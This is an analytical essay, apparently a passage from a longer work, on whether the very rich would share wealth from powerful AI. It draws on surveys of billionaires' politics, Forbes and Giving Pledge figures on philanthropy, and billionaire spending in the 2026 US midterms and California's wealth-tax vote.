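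This is awkward for the optimists, who expect powerful people to be generous once generosity costs them almost nothing. Helping cost the rich nothing in this experiment, and they still chose to help less. The optimists can fairly reply that every dollar for one worker came out of another worker's pay. In a world of abundance, a ruler could make the poor better off without taking anything from anybody, and even one who dislikes confiscation might be happy to do that.

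These rich people weren't selfish in general, either. They gave a larger fraction of their income to charity than other respondents did, and they trusted government about as much. Their idea of fairness set them apart. Accounting for it shrank the gap between rich and poor in support for redistribution by up to 45 percent. If AI makes a few people enormously powerful, luck will probably have a lot to do with who they are. Someone who thinks lucky winnings are fairly earned can share them out of kindness, but he won't feel obliged to.

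### Billionaires who keep quiet

Hardly any billionaires take part in surveys, so for *Billionaires and Stealth Politics*, Page, Seawright and Lacombe used automated web searches to collect almost everything the 100 richest American billionaires had publicly said or done about several policy issues over ten years. They concluded that billionaires had chosen "stealth politics" on some of the most important issues, including taxes, immigration and Social Security (the US public pension system), trying to influence policy while avoiding public debate about it.

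Most of them gave large sums to politics. In a summary quoted by Common Dreams (2018), the three researchers said the money went towards "unpopular, inequality-exacerbating, highly conservative economic policies". This description fits the Chicago interviews much better than it fits the founders.

The silence also makes famous billionaires a misleading sample. Jacobin's *The Hidden Billionaires* (2019) named Warren Buffett and Bill Gates among the few outspoken exceptions. Someone who judged the whole group by those two would conclude that billionaires worry a lot about inequality and want to pay more tax. The billionaires who talk most about their politics are presumably those who expect the public to like their views.

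Donations show what a person wants less precisely than survey answers do. A donor who cares only about taxes has to fund a party's immigration policy along with its tax policy. People may also stay silent about their aims for innocent reasons, such as not wanting to annoy customers. But it is hard to see why people with popular aims would so consistently keep quiet about them.

### Where the technology money went

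In 2024, more than 80 percent of political giving by the 100 wealthiest Americans went to Republicans, according to a Washington Post analysis in the Star Tribune's *How billionaires took over American politics*. Musk alone gave $294 million. Beth Reinhard, one of the Post's reporters, said in an interview carried by SCETV, a South Carolina public broadcaster, that the technology industry was a big part of the shift toward Republicans. A reader of the founder survey in 2017 would probably have expected technology fortunes to keep supporting Democrats, because most of the Democratic donors in the study thought technology entrepreneurs would gain influence in the party and almost none thought they would lose it.

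The share of founders' money going to each party can change even if no founder changed their mind or misstated their views, because one large donation can shift the total while barely affecting a survey that counts each founder once. Suppose that 75 founders each give $100,000 to Democrats and 25 each give $100,000 to Republicans, so Republicans get 25 percent of the money. The next year, they all give the same amounts again, and one founder who had never given before gives Republicans $30 million. The Republican share rises to 81 percent, though a new survey would look almost identical to the old one.

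Something like this did happen. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a group that works on campaign finance, told CBS News that what was new in 2024 was that people "not previously committed" spent hundreds of millions of dollars to elect Republicans. As late as June 2024, an article in the Los Angeles Times (2024) about Silicon Valley's Trump supporters reported an analysis of $25.8 million in campaign contributions, 72 percent of which still went to Democrats. A few very large donations could easily exceed that total.

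Giving by other billionaires also favoured Republicans in 2024. The campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness found that about $1.84 billion, or 70 percent, of the giving by the 100 biggest billionaire families went to committees backing Republicans that year (Fortune, 2026). Without Musk's $294 million, the share would still be about 66 percent. Many of these families made their money outside technology, so their giving may reflect the ordinary conservatism of the very rich more than any change among founders.

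Some people did switch sides. The Hill reported that Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser, gave to Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg when they were competing for the 2020 Democratic nomination. He began giving to Republicans in late 2021. But a person can switch like this without changing their views. Suppose a founder agrees with Democrats about redistribution, trade and social issues and with Republicans about regulation. She votes Democratic when regulation makes up a quarter of what she cares about, but Republican if a lawsuit against her company raises that to 60 percent. Her answers to the 2017 questionnaire would be the same in both cases.

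Many people in the industry describe themselves roughly this way. Shervin Pishevar, an investor who once raised money for Barack Obama, said that the Democratic party he knew under Obama no longer exists, and Truthdig found that people in both of Silicon Valley's political camps tended to think the parties had changed and they hadn't. That belief is flattering, but they did have real changes to react to. Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, pointed to the Biden administration's antitrust case against Google and its generally stricter approach to the industry. He also guessed, while acknowledging that he had no survey evidence, that founders had moved right on newer issues such as Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech.

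Nobody seems to have repeated the founder survey since, and the substitutes are poor. In *Silicon Valley's shift from blue to red is a mirage*, Markoff and Siegel (2025) used the 2024 election results to argue that the area is still liberal. Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, voted for Harris by 68 percent to 28, though the result had swung 8 points since 2020, as Fortune (2025) reported. But those voters are mostly employees and their neighbours, whose politics reveal little about the people who own the companies. Quartz reported a survey of venture capitalists in which 89 percent strongly agreed that a "handful of billionaires" could not speak for the industry, but the respondents had all signed a pledge to support Harris and so were likely to agree. A better study would ask the founders who replied in 2017 the same questions again, along with how they now vote and which issues matter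 most to them.

#### When an opinion starts to cost money

Stated views may also predict less about people as they become more powerful. Broockman and colleagues note that even a rational person may ignore self-interest when expressing a political opinion, if he enjoys standing up for what he thinks is right and his choice is very unlikely to affect the result. A founder with $3 million can support a tax on millionaires under those conditions, because his support won't bring it about. A billionaire can spend enough to affect the result, so he has more reason to consider his own interests. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, had spent $82 million by July 2026 fighting a proposed 5 percent tax on billionaires in California, according to *Tech billionaires spend $120M against California tax* (Stan, 2026).

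Brin may never have shared the other founders' views, and a person can consistently support taxes on income while opposing a tax on wealth. Still, the people who answered the survey risked very little by doing so, and someone with an AI workforce would have far more to lose from a tax and be far more able to stop it.

### Sharing money and sharing control

Nothing in these studies suggests that rich people wish others harm. Broockman and colleagues came closest to testing this when they measured authoritarianism, which here means a tendency to punish people who depart from accepted norms. They asked, for example, whether obedience or self-reliance matters more in a child, and whether curiosity or good manners does. Founders scored very low on authoritarianism, low on racial resentment, and high on feeling like citizens of the world. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that a powerful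 enough founder would force one way of life on everybody.

Founders were much less liberal about who should be in charge. They preferred that private organisations run publicly funded programmes, and more disagreed than agreed that the government runs programmes for the poor well. The things they most wanted to weaken, such as unions and rules about firing people, constrain people like themselves. A founder with these views who gained an AI workforce might give away a great deal while resisting anyone who tried to tell him how.

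None of these researchers asked whether people enjoy having power over others, which is what worries Herd's opponent most. A founder who loved to dominate people would want weak unions and easy firing, but so would one who simply thought companies work better that way. The two could have given the same answers to the questionnaire.

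## How much the very rich give away

Giving is stronger evidence of goodwill than questionnaire answers, because donors give up something of their own. By 2025, the 400 richest Americans had given away about 4.6 percent of their wealth. A few had given away a third or more, while a much larger number had given almost nothing.

### What counts as giving

The 4.6 percent comes from Forbes, which rates the generosity of everyone on its list of the 400 richest Americans. Forbes bases the rating on the *giving share*, which is lifetime gifts divided by the sum of those gifts and current net worth. Someone who has given away $2 billion and has $8 billion left has a giving share of 20 percent. It converts the share into a score: 1 for under 1 percent, 2 for 1 to 5 percent, 3 for 5 to 10 percent, 4 for 10 to 20 percent, and 5 for anything higher.

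Forbes counts only money that has been paid out. It excludes pledges and money still held in a donor's private foundation, a charity that one family usually funds and controls. The donor gets a tax deduction for giving money to the foundation, but the people it is meant to help get nothing until the foundation pays it out. Forbes also excludes money still held in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity from which the donor can recommend grants at any time.

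A donor's giving share depends heavily on what counts as giving. Suppose a woman with $10 billion gives $1 billion to hospitals and $4 billion to her own foundation, which hasn't spent any of it yet. She has $5 billion left. Forbes would put her giving share at about 17 percent, while anyone who counts money as soon as it leaves her hands would put it at 50 percent. Even Forbes may be too lenient. *Do the Forbes Philanthropy Scores Give Foundation Donors Too Much Credit?* (2022) objects that Forbes's estimates include some foundation costs, such as trustees' salaries, that shouldn't count as charity.

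Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes* reproduces Forbes's 2025 figures on giving by the 400 richest Americans. They had given away $319 billion over their lifetimes and were still worth $6.6 trillion. About 74 percent had given less than 5 percent of their wealth, and 40 percent had given less than 1 percent. Only eleven people had given 20 percent or more. Forbes found no information about the giving of another 31.

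In 2020, when Forbes began counting only money paid out, 62 percent of the list scored 1 or 2, meaning they had given away less than 5 percent of their wealth, according to figures in Inside Philanthropy's *Forbes’ Adjusted Rankings Reveal Swelling Fortunes, Meager Rates of Giving*. By 2025 the share was 74 percent, but about half of that rise came from Forbes scoring more people, 369 compared with the 332 it could score in 2020. Among people with a score, the share who had given away less than 5 percent rose from 74 percent in 2020 to 80 percent in 2025.

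The overall share also fell, from 5 percent in 2024 to 4.6 percent in 2025. The 400 gave another $32 billion in between, but their wealth grew faster than their giving. It reached $8 trillion in 2026, so they would have had to give about $67 billion in a year to keep the share at 4.6 percent. If they gave only $32 billion again, the share fell to about 4.2 percent.

A falling share therefore doesn't mean anyone became less generous. But the share is low even by ordinary people's standards. Suppose a hypothetical nurse earns $60,000 a year, gives 2 percent of it to charity for 40 years and retires with $400,000. Her giving share is about 11 percent, which Forbes would score as a 4.

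### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, while they are alive or in their wills. The promise isn't legally binding, and nobody at the Pledge checks whether they keep it.

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American think tank the Institute for Policy Studies, examines the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the pledge in its first year. Thirty-two of them were still billionaires, and together they had given away 17.8 percent of their wealth. Laura and John Arnold were the only living couple who had given away more than half, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. Of 22 American signers who had died, eight had given away at least half. One of them, the duty-free shopping magnate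 Chuck Feeney, gave away his whole $8 billion fortune and spent his last years in a modest flat.

These shares are not comparable with Forbes's, because Collins and colleagues count money when it enters a foundation. The difference is large, since about 80 percent of the $206 billion that the original signers had given went to private foundations. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) reports that foundations with more than $1 billion paid out a median of 5.1 percent of their assets in 2024, just above the legal minimum of 5 percent. Foundations in general earned about 7.2 percent a year on their investments over five years, and a foundation that earns that much while paying out 5.1 percent will keep growing indefinitely.

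#### Fortunes that outgrow the gifts

The 32 signers who were still billionaires were worth $908 billion, 283 percent more than in 2010. Collins and colleagues calculate growth of almost 19 percent a year by dividing 283 percent by 15 years, which ignores compounding. The compound rate is about 9.4 percent a year.

That growth is net of whatever they gave away. To hold their combined wealth at its 2010 level of about $237 billion, they would have had to give away an additional $22 billion or so each year. Holding it at $908 billion would take about $85 billion a year. For comparison, individuals in the United States gave a total of $394 billion in 2025 (Fore 2026, *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard,’ Americans gave a record*).

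The 283 percent figure is subject to survivorship bias, though, because it leaves out everyone who is no longer a billionaire. That includes seven signers who, by the institute's estimate, dropped below $1 billion largely because they gave so much away. David and Barbara Green, who founded the craft chain Hobby Lobby, are among the seven. They gave ownership of the company to charity, which seems to put their giving well past half their wealth. So the claim that only one living couple has met the pledge is probably too harsh.

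The figures for the dead are also unreliable. Collins and colleagues give the combined wealth of all 22 at death as $43.4 billion, but give the combined wealth of 14 of them as $59 billion. Some estates were still unsettled. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, died in 2018 with $20 billion, and seven years later it remained unclear how much of it would go to charity.

The institute isn't neutral. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) describes it as progressive, and the institute's report recommends taxing wealth so that such fortunes don't build up. But Chuck Collins, who gave away his own inheritance in 1986, told the Chronicle that the signers weren't to blame for getting richer and that the cause was the way the economy is organised.

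In a statement quoted in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025), the Pledge complained of a "misleading picture" and said that the report relied on incomplete data and excluded gifts to foundations. The complaint about incomplete data is fair, because some donors use anonymous funds or private companies that don't have to disclose what they give. But the Pledge is wrong about foundations, since the calculation counts gifts to them in full. Living signers haven't broken their promise, because they can still keep it in their wills.

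### How much donors differ

Rich donors differ enormously, so averages are of limited use for predicting what one very powerful person would do. The table counts money as given once it leaves the donor, even if it goes to the donor's own foundation. The figures for MacKenzie Scott come from *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts* (Lake, 2026), and those for Warren Buffett come from *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* (Hanson, 2026). The rest are the institute's estimates from 2025.

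| Donor | Given so far | Wealth left | Giving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacKenzie Scott | $26.2 billion | $37 billion | 41% |
| Warren Buffett | $66 billion | $157.5 billion | 30% |
| Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates | $58 billion | $136 billion | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | $9.8 billion | $243 billion | 4% |
| Elon Musk | $8.4 billion | $364 billion | 2% |
| Larry Ellison | $1 billion | $162 billion | under 1% |

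All of them have signed the Pledge. The investor George Soros never did, but he has the highest giving share on the Forbes list, at 76 percent. He has committed more than $32 billion to his foundations, and Forbes estimated in 2024 that $21 billion of it had been paid out (Lake, 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*).

MacKenzie Scott received $38 billion in Amazon shares when she divorced Jeff Bezos in 2019. She has since given away more than two thirds of that amount, but she is still worth nearly as much as when she started. In 2025 she gave about $7 billion, a little over a third of the $19.2 billion that Americans gave in very large gifts that year.

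Buffett died on December 1, 2026. His remaining Berkshire Hathaway shares will go to four family foundations by the end of 2034, but the foundations can take longer to spend the money. He wrote that he and his children had won the "ovarian lottery". Cohn and colleagues found that the opposite attitude to luck is more common among the rich.

The estimate of Musk's giving depends most on what counts as a gift. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* took its figure from Forbes's 2026 count, which includes only money paid out. The institute's more lenient method gave 2 percent in 2025, and would still give over 1 percent if his fortune had doubled since. Most of the difference is money he has given to his foundation or other intermediaries. In 2021 he gave the foundation $5.7 billion in Tesla shares, which Collins and colleagues estimate saved him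 about $4.6 billion in tax. The foundation's grants have gone to a school his children attended, a charity his brother managed and a group fighting congestion on the road he took to work.

Musk calls philanthropy "very hard" and has argued that his companies are a form of it. He has a point, since the giving share leaves out any good that a business does for strangers, as well as any harm. But a company that also makes its owner rich is weak evidence of what he would do for people if he gained nothing from it.

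AI founders have made larger promises. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, far more than the tenth in Scott Alexander's joke about terraformed moons. Forbes would not count the money as given until it was paid out, and those who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 have been slow to give, which is a reason for caution.

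#### Who the generous ones are

Good Good Good's *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away* lists the world's five richest people as Musk, Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Bezos and Zuckerberg. None of them is among the eleven people with Forbes's top score for giving in 2025. This is partly because giving money away moves people down the rankings, and a soaring share price lowers the fraction of their wealth they have given. Still, the people who most resemble someone made powerful by AI are not among the most generous. Similarly, only 19 of the 50 biggest American donors of 2025 were among the 400 richest Americans (Fortune, 2026).

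Five of the eleven are women whose wealth came largely from a business that a husband or former husband built: Edythe Broad, Melinda French Gates, Lynn Schusterman, MacKenzie Scott and Marilyn Simons. That is a high proportion, given how few billionaires are women. It fits the idea of selection, since the drive that builds a huge fortune may make a person reluctant to part with it, and these women didn't need that drive to get the money. However, five is a small sample, and some of them may be carrying out plans they made with their husbands.

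### What giving rates suggest about AI

People have cited Forbes's numbers in an online argument about who would benefit if developers made AI that does what its owners want. A pessimist argued that the owners would use nearly all of its output for their own purposes, pointing out that the median American gives nothing to fight global poverty. An optimist objected that a reasonable fraction of extremely wealthy people have committed a large part of their money to charity, and that even if they did so mostly to look good, the same motive might lead the AI's owners to help others too.

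A sceptic answered with Forbes's figures for 2023, which showed that the 400 richest Americans had given away a little over $250 billion, or less than 6 percent of their wealth. The sceptic thought this suggested that billionaires are mostly selfish, like everybody else, and that becoming thousands of times richer doesn't make people much less selfish. The optimist largely agreed, but thought the record supported a naive guess that AI's owners would give away about 10 percent. The pessimist's argument seemed to imply about 0.1 percent.

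The optimist's argument that the rich will give in order to look good depends on other people admiring giving. Among technology billionaires, that admiration may be declining. The investor Peter Thiel has called the Giving Pledge an "Epstein-adjacent fake boomer club" (Lichtenberg 2026, *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'*). Someone with an obedient AI workforce would also have less need for other people's good opinion.

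#### Gifts at death

The two also disagreed about promises to give money away after death. The sceptic thought these were poor evidence of altruism, because the dead have no selfish use for money. (The sceptic allowed one exception, for people who have their bodies frozen and leave a trust fund for their revival.)

This leaves out heirs. Money left to charity can't go to your children, and many people choose their children. The banker David Rockefeller died with $3.3 billion, but most of it was in trusts for his children and only about $700 million was left for charity. Buffett could have done the same but didn't. A bequest is evidence of how someone weighs strangers against family, even if it shows little about how he weighs strangers against himself.

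Taxes also influence the choice. Albert Lee Ueltschi, who made his money in aviation safety, wrote his will so that charities would get nothing if there was no estate tax when he died. According to Collins and colleagues, the charities received money only because Congress had brought the tax back by 2012. Some of what looks like generosity at death is therefore a response to taxes, and a person powerful enough to avoid taxes wouldn't have that reason to give.

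The sceptic's conclusion is still roughly right for people made powerful by AI, but for a different reason. They might live far longer than anyone does now, so a promise that falls due at death might never have to be kept. Living signers are therefore a better guide than dead ones to how much someone who doesn't expect to die would give. By the institute's count, signers who had died had given an average of 43 percent, compared with 17.8 percent for living billionaires who signed in 2010.

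#### Faster growth and smaller shares

The share given away may fall below its current level if wealth grows very fast. Suppose people give away a fraction *g* of their wealth each year, and what they keep grows at a rate *r*. After a long time, their giving share settles at about *g* / (*g* + *r*). The Forbes 400 give roughly 0.5 percent of their wealth a year. With growth of 10 percent, the formula yields 4.8 percent, close to what Forbes found. If AI raised growth to 30 percent and donors still gave 0.5 percent a year, the share would fall to about 1.6 percent.

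Donors might change their habits, and Herd expects people to become more generous once power lets them give with little sacrifice. But most billionaires could already lose a tenth of their wealth without giving up any ordinary comfort, and American tax relief can cover up to 74 percent of a very rich donor's gift, by the institute's estimate. Even so, most of the 400 have given away less than 5 percent of their wealth.

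One explanation is that giving away wealth means giving up control, even when it doesn't affect their comfort. A founder's wealth is mostly shares, and shares carry votes. Zuckerberg and Chan do most of their giving through the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a company rather than a charity. They get no tax deduction when they put shares into it, but they keep control of the shares and can also use the money for investments and political contributions. They seem willing to sacrifice a good deal to keep control, and AI that made goods cheap would not make losing control matter less to them.

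### Whether a small share would be enough

Optimists respond to low giving rates by arguing that a small share of a vast fortune would still be enough. A tenth of billionaires' wealth in 2025 would come to about $184 for each person alive, and a thousandth to $1.84. For everybody to receive $50,000 at today's prices, billionaires' fortunes would have to grow about 270-fold if they gave a tenth, or about 27,000-fold if they gave a thousandth. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take about 21 years in the first case and 39 in the second, so the difference between giving 10 percent and 0.1 percent would largely be a delay of about 18 years.

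Eighteen years is a long time for someone who has lost their job to a machine. The calculation also assumes that growth continues, that things people need don't become more expensive, and that donors divide the money equally, which they don't do today. Collins and colleagues found that wealthy people give disproportionately to universities, medical centres, museums and concert halls. At least 24 of the original 57 signers gave most of their gifts to institutions they had founded. If only a tenth of the gifts went to people in general, fortunes would have to grow ten times as large to have the same effect, which would take about another nine years.

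A more serious problem is that a giving share doesn't reflect what the donor does with the rest. Forbes would give the same score to two people who each give away 5 percent, even if one spends the other 95 percent on harmless luxuries and the other spends part of it on surveillance or on rivalry with other owners. The first would leave everybody better off, but the second might not.

#### Who should decide

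Whether a gift is enough also depends on who chooses what it is for. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power that nobody holds to account, because a foundation has no voters or customers who can reject it. A foundation can also follow its founder's instructions forever, and the public pays for part of it through tax deductions.

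Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations. He thinks they can be useful to a democracy when they pay for long, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid, as long as the public later decides which results to adopt.

Alexander defended the donors in *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019). He argued that the Gates Foundation had probably saved around ten million lives. Billionaires attract much less criticism for buying yachts, he argued, and making them feel attacked for giving could lead them to give less, so that more people die. He also doubted that a government would spend the same money as well, particularly on foreigners, who have no vote. In response to the worry that philanthropy gives billionaires too much power, he calculated that the US government spent about 400 times as much each year as billionaires gave.

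This is a strong defence of philanthropy as it was in 2019. Bed nets protect children from malaria whether or not anyone elected the person who paid for them. But part of the defence depends on private giving being small relative to government spending. Private donors are a useful supplement when an elected government spends 400 times as much and there are many other donors to turn to. If a few owners of AI controlled most of the economy, that ratio could be reversed, and people whom the donors overlooked would have nowhere else to go.

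Charities already depend on rich donors in this way. Buffett gave the Gates Foundation more than $47 billion over two decades and then, in July 2026, left it out of his annual gifts. He said his children were ready to distribute the money, though he also called Gates's association with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "distasteful". Zuckerberg and Chan moved their grants away from racial justice and similar causes around the time Meta dropped its diversity programmes, and some groups that had relied on them lost their funding. The donors were entitled to change their minds. But a population that lived on one owner's gifts could not look for other supporters, as a foundation or charity can.

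Scott gives up more of this control than most. Many of her gifts come with no restrictions, so the charities decide how to use the money. She still chooses the charities and rarely explains her choices. In 2025 she was missing from the Chronicle of Philanthropy's list of the top 50 donors because she declined to provide details of any gifts to her donor-advised funds.

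## How the very rich seek influence and how often they get their way

A rich person who wants influence beyond his own company can pay for election campaigns, buy a place where people get their news, or own something that governments need. Campaign spending doesn't reliably work. In the 2026 US midterms, most billionaire money backed the party that lost both houses of Congress, though in California billionaires helped defeat a tax on their own wealth. Musk is one of the few people who own infrastructure that matters in a war, and it let him make military decisions for another country without winning a vote or persuading anyone.

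### Money in elections

US law caps what one person can give directly to a candidate for Congress at $3,500 per election. Very large donations mostly go to *super PACs*, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. The Supreme Court opened the way for these committees in 2010 with its *Citizens United* decision. *Billionaires Buying Elections* (Welch, 2026), an analysis from the political arm of Americans for Tax Fairness, reports that the 15 largest midterm donors spent a combined total of less than $15 million in 2006. By late August 2026, the top 15 billionaire families had already spent $962 million.

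*The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) cites a New York Times count in which 20 people put more than $2 billion into federal races. It also cites OpenSecrets, which tracks political money and found that 100 people supplied 64 percent of the spending by outside groups (super PACs and other organisations independent of the candidates). The table gives OpenSecrets' totals for five of the largest donors, from records up to mid-October.

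| Donor | Outside spending | Main focus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $445.5 million | Texas Senate seat and other close races | Lost Texas; Democrats won both chambers |
| Richard Uihlein | $142 million | Republican candidates for Congress | Democrats won both chambers |
| Jeff Yass | $109 million | Vivek Ramaswamy for governor of Ohio | Ramaswamy lost, 45% to 52% |
| Miriam Adelson | $66.1 million | Republicans in close Senate races | Democrats won the Senate |
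| Michael Bloomberg | $57.9 million | Democratic House, governors, gun safety | Democrats won the House and most governorships |

Later filings raised Musk's total. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) reported a Bloomberg News count of $486 million. Porter (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*, put the total at $515 million and noted that Musk's own super PAC refunded him $20 million after the election. Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, reported that more than $200 million went into the Texas Senate race. Musk's candidate there, Ken Paxton, lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Texas Senate race since 1988. Of the 106 candidates Musk backed nationwide, 44 lost.

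Losing this much money barely affects Musk. *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (Colvin, 2026) reported that his fortune has hovered around $1 trillion this year. He therefore spent about a twentieth of 1 percent of it, which is like a household with $200,000 giving $100. In May 2025, after an expensive defeat in a Wisconsin court election, Musk said he would spend much less on politics in future, but by October 2026 he had passed his 2024 total.

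#### How the money divided

The Democrats won with roughly as much money as the Republicans. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, which adds up federal filings, found that outside groups spent $1.91 billion on the Republican side of the congressional races and $1.71 billion on the Democratic side. *2026 Midterm Money Tracker*, which also counts spending by the candidates' own campaigns, found that 53 percent of the money backed Democrats. A candidate's dollar also buys more broadcast advertising than a super PAC's, because American broadcasters must offer candidates, but not super PACs, their lowest rates in the weeks before an election. Still, Republicans outspent Democrats on advertising across the election cycle, for the first time in over a decade, according to a CNBC report carried in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026).

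The biggest donors leaned much further toward the Republicans. By Semblen's count, the 25 largest gave at least $849 million to groups on the Republican side and $173 million to groups on the Democratic side. If those groups had spent that much less and nobody had made up the difference, outside spending would have been about $1.06 billion for Republicans and $1.54 billion for Democrats. So the largest donors may have kept the Republicans from being badly outspent, though the party still lost.

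Musk similarly told a conference that he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much for so little, but that the result might have been much worse without his money. Commander (2026), in *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses*, reported that Musk's stated aim was to stop Democrats from having a supermajority across the White House, Senate and House. He could claim success by that standard, but Democrats could not have won all three in that election because the presidency wasn't on the ballot.

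AI companies and their founders are the most likely to decide who gets powerful AI first, and they too already spend money on choosing the legislators who would regulate it. *Billionaires are flooding the midterms with cash* (Lake, 2026) reported in July that AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million, including $27 million in a fight over one Manhattan seat between groups aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and Anthropic gave at least $40 million through a nonprofit, according to The Daily Signal's *The New Kingmakers*.

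#### California's tax on billionaires

The 5 percent tax that Sergey Brin was fighting in July went before voters in November 2026 as Proposition 40. It was a one-time tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion. A healthcare workers' union put it on the ballot and expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare, but the state's Legislative Analyst estimated "tens of billions".

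Wealthy opponents of California's wealth tax spent $378.4 million on defeating it and on related measures, while supporters raised $33.5 million (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*). Brin gave about $102 million of the opponents' total. Voters rejected the tax by 52.8 percent to 47.2 percent (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*).

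The opponents also won a new protection by putting a rival measure, Proposition 42, on the ballot (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). It amends the state constitution to ban new taxes on owning personal property, which includes shares, retirement accounts and stakes in businesses but not real estate. If both measures had passed, the one with more votes would generally have prevailed. Proposition 42 passed with just over 51 percent of the vote, according to the Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. It led by 2.6 points when the Associated Press called the result on November 13, with about 96 percent of the votes counted (Political Wire, 2026, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*).

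The union plans to try again in 2028, but it will now have to get past a constitutional ban. A billionaire whose only aim was to avoid this tax is now better protected than if nobody had proposed it.

Some of the billionaires' influence came from their ability to leave California, not from campaign spending. Brin and Google's other co-founder, Larry Page, began cutting ties with the state before the vote, and Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax partly because he thought rich residents would leave. California's budget relies heavily on their income taxes, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). A governor who fears losing that revenue has to consider what billionaires want even if they donate nothing to politics.

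Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years, but he also prepared for the tax. He arranged a share deal with Meta that would help him pay without losing his stake in the company, taking steps to keep control as he had with his giving. Some Meta shareholders have sued to block the deal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California rejects billionaire tax after Brin spends $102m to stop it*.

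#### Why the results don't settle what the money did

The Texas and California results don't prove whether billionaires can buy elections, because nobody can know how those elections would have gone without the money.

The opposite mistake is to judge money's influence by how often the bigger spender wins, because donors like to back likely winners. Semblen found that the better-funded candidate won 330 of 366 congressional races between two nominees, or 90 percent. Money need not decide any races to produce that rate. Suppose that 80 out of 100 races are safe, and that the favourite in each attracts more money and wins. In the other 20, money makes no difference, so the better-funded candidate wins half of them by chance. The better-funded candidate then wins 90 of the 100 races. Lake gives the same warning about the historical record, in which the bigger spender wins about nine in ten House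 races and eight in ten Senate races.

California's result has other possible explanations. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, argued that voters in the state have long used the ballot to reject or limit taxes. The Democratic side was also divided. The state party and Senator Bernie Sanders supported Proposition 40, while Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the California Teachers Association opposed it. About seven in ten voters aged 65 or over voted no, according to the Associated Press's poll, and most of them were presumably wary of new taxes without any billionaire's influence.

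Still, the campaign could have decided either result by persuading only a few voters. Proposition 40 would have tied if 2.8 percent of voters had switched from no to yes, and Proposition 42 would have tied if 1.3 percent had switched from yes to no. Effects that small are very hard to detect in a single election.

The spending also made financial sense even if it probably changed nothing. The union put the tax at $100 billion, so $378 million was worth spending if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by about 0.4 percentage points. The size of a campaign is therefore weak evidence of how confident its backers were that it would work, and even weaker evidence of how well it worked.

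#### When campaign spending matters

Researchers have found better ways to measure the effect of campaign spending than comparing winners with losers. Steven Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, looked at House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Because the candidates' personal qualities stayed roughly the same between contests, he could more easily separate the effect of spending from that of candidate quality. He found that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars gained a candidate only about a third of a percentage point of the vote.

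Experiments support the same conclusion for general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters and left others alone. Its best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. It did find effects in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters can't simply follow their party. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that television advertising mattered more in contests for lower offices than in presidential races, probably because voters know less about the candidates.

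On this evidence, Texas was a poor place for Musk to spend $200 million, because most voters there knew which party they supported and the other side had plenty of money too. If spending decided either contest, it was much more likely to be California's vote on Proposition 40, where the tax was unfamiliar, the ballot carried no party labels and one side had more than ten times as much money as the other.

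But that rule isn't dependable. Paxton reached the general election by beating Senator John Cornyn in a Republican primary, where party labels can't help voters choose. The Washington Examiner's *Midterm Countdown* (2026) reported that Republicans and their allies had spent more than $100 million trying to save Cornyn.

Winning elections is also only part of getting one's way. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) compared 1,779 policy proposals with opinion polls and concluded that well-off Americans and organised interest groups had substantial influence on government policy, while average citizens had almost no independent influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed about 90 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent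 of the time, only slightly more often than middle-income Americans.

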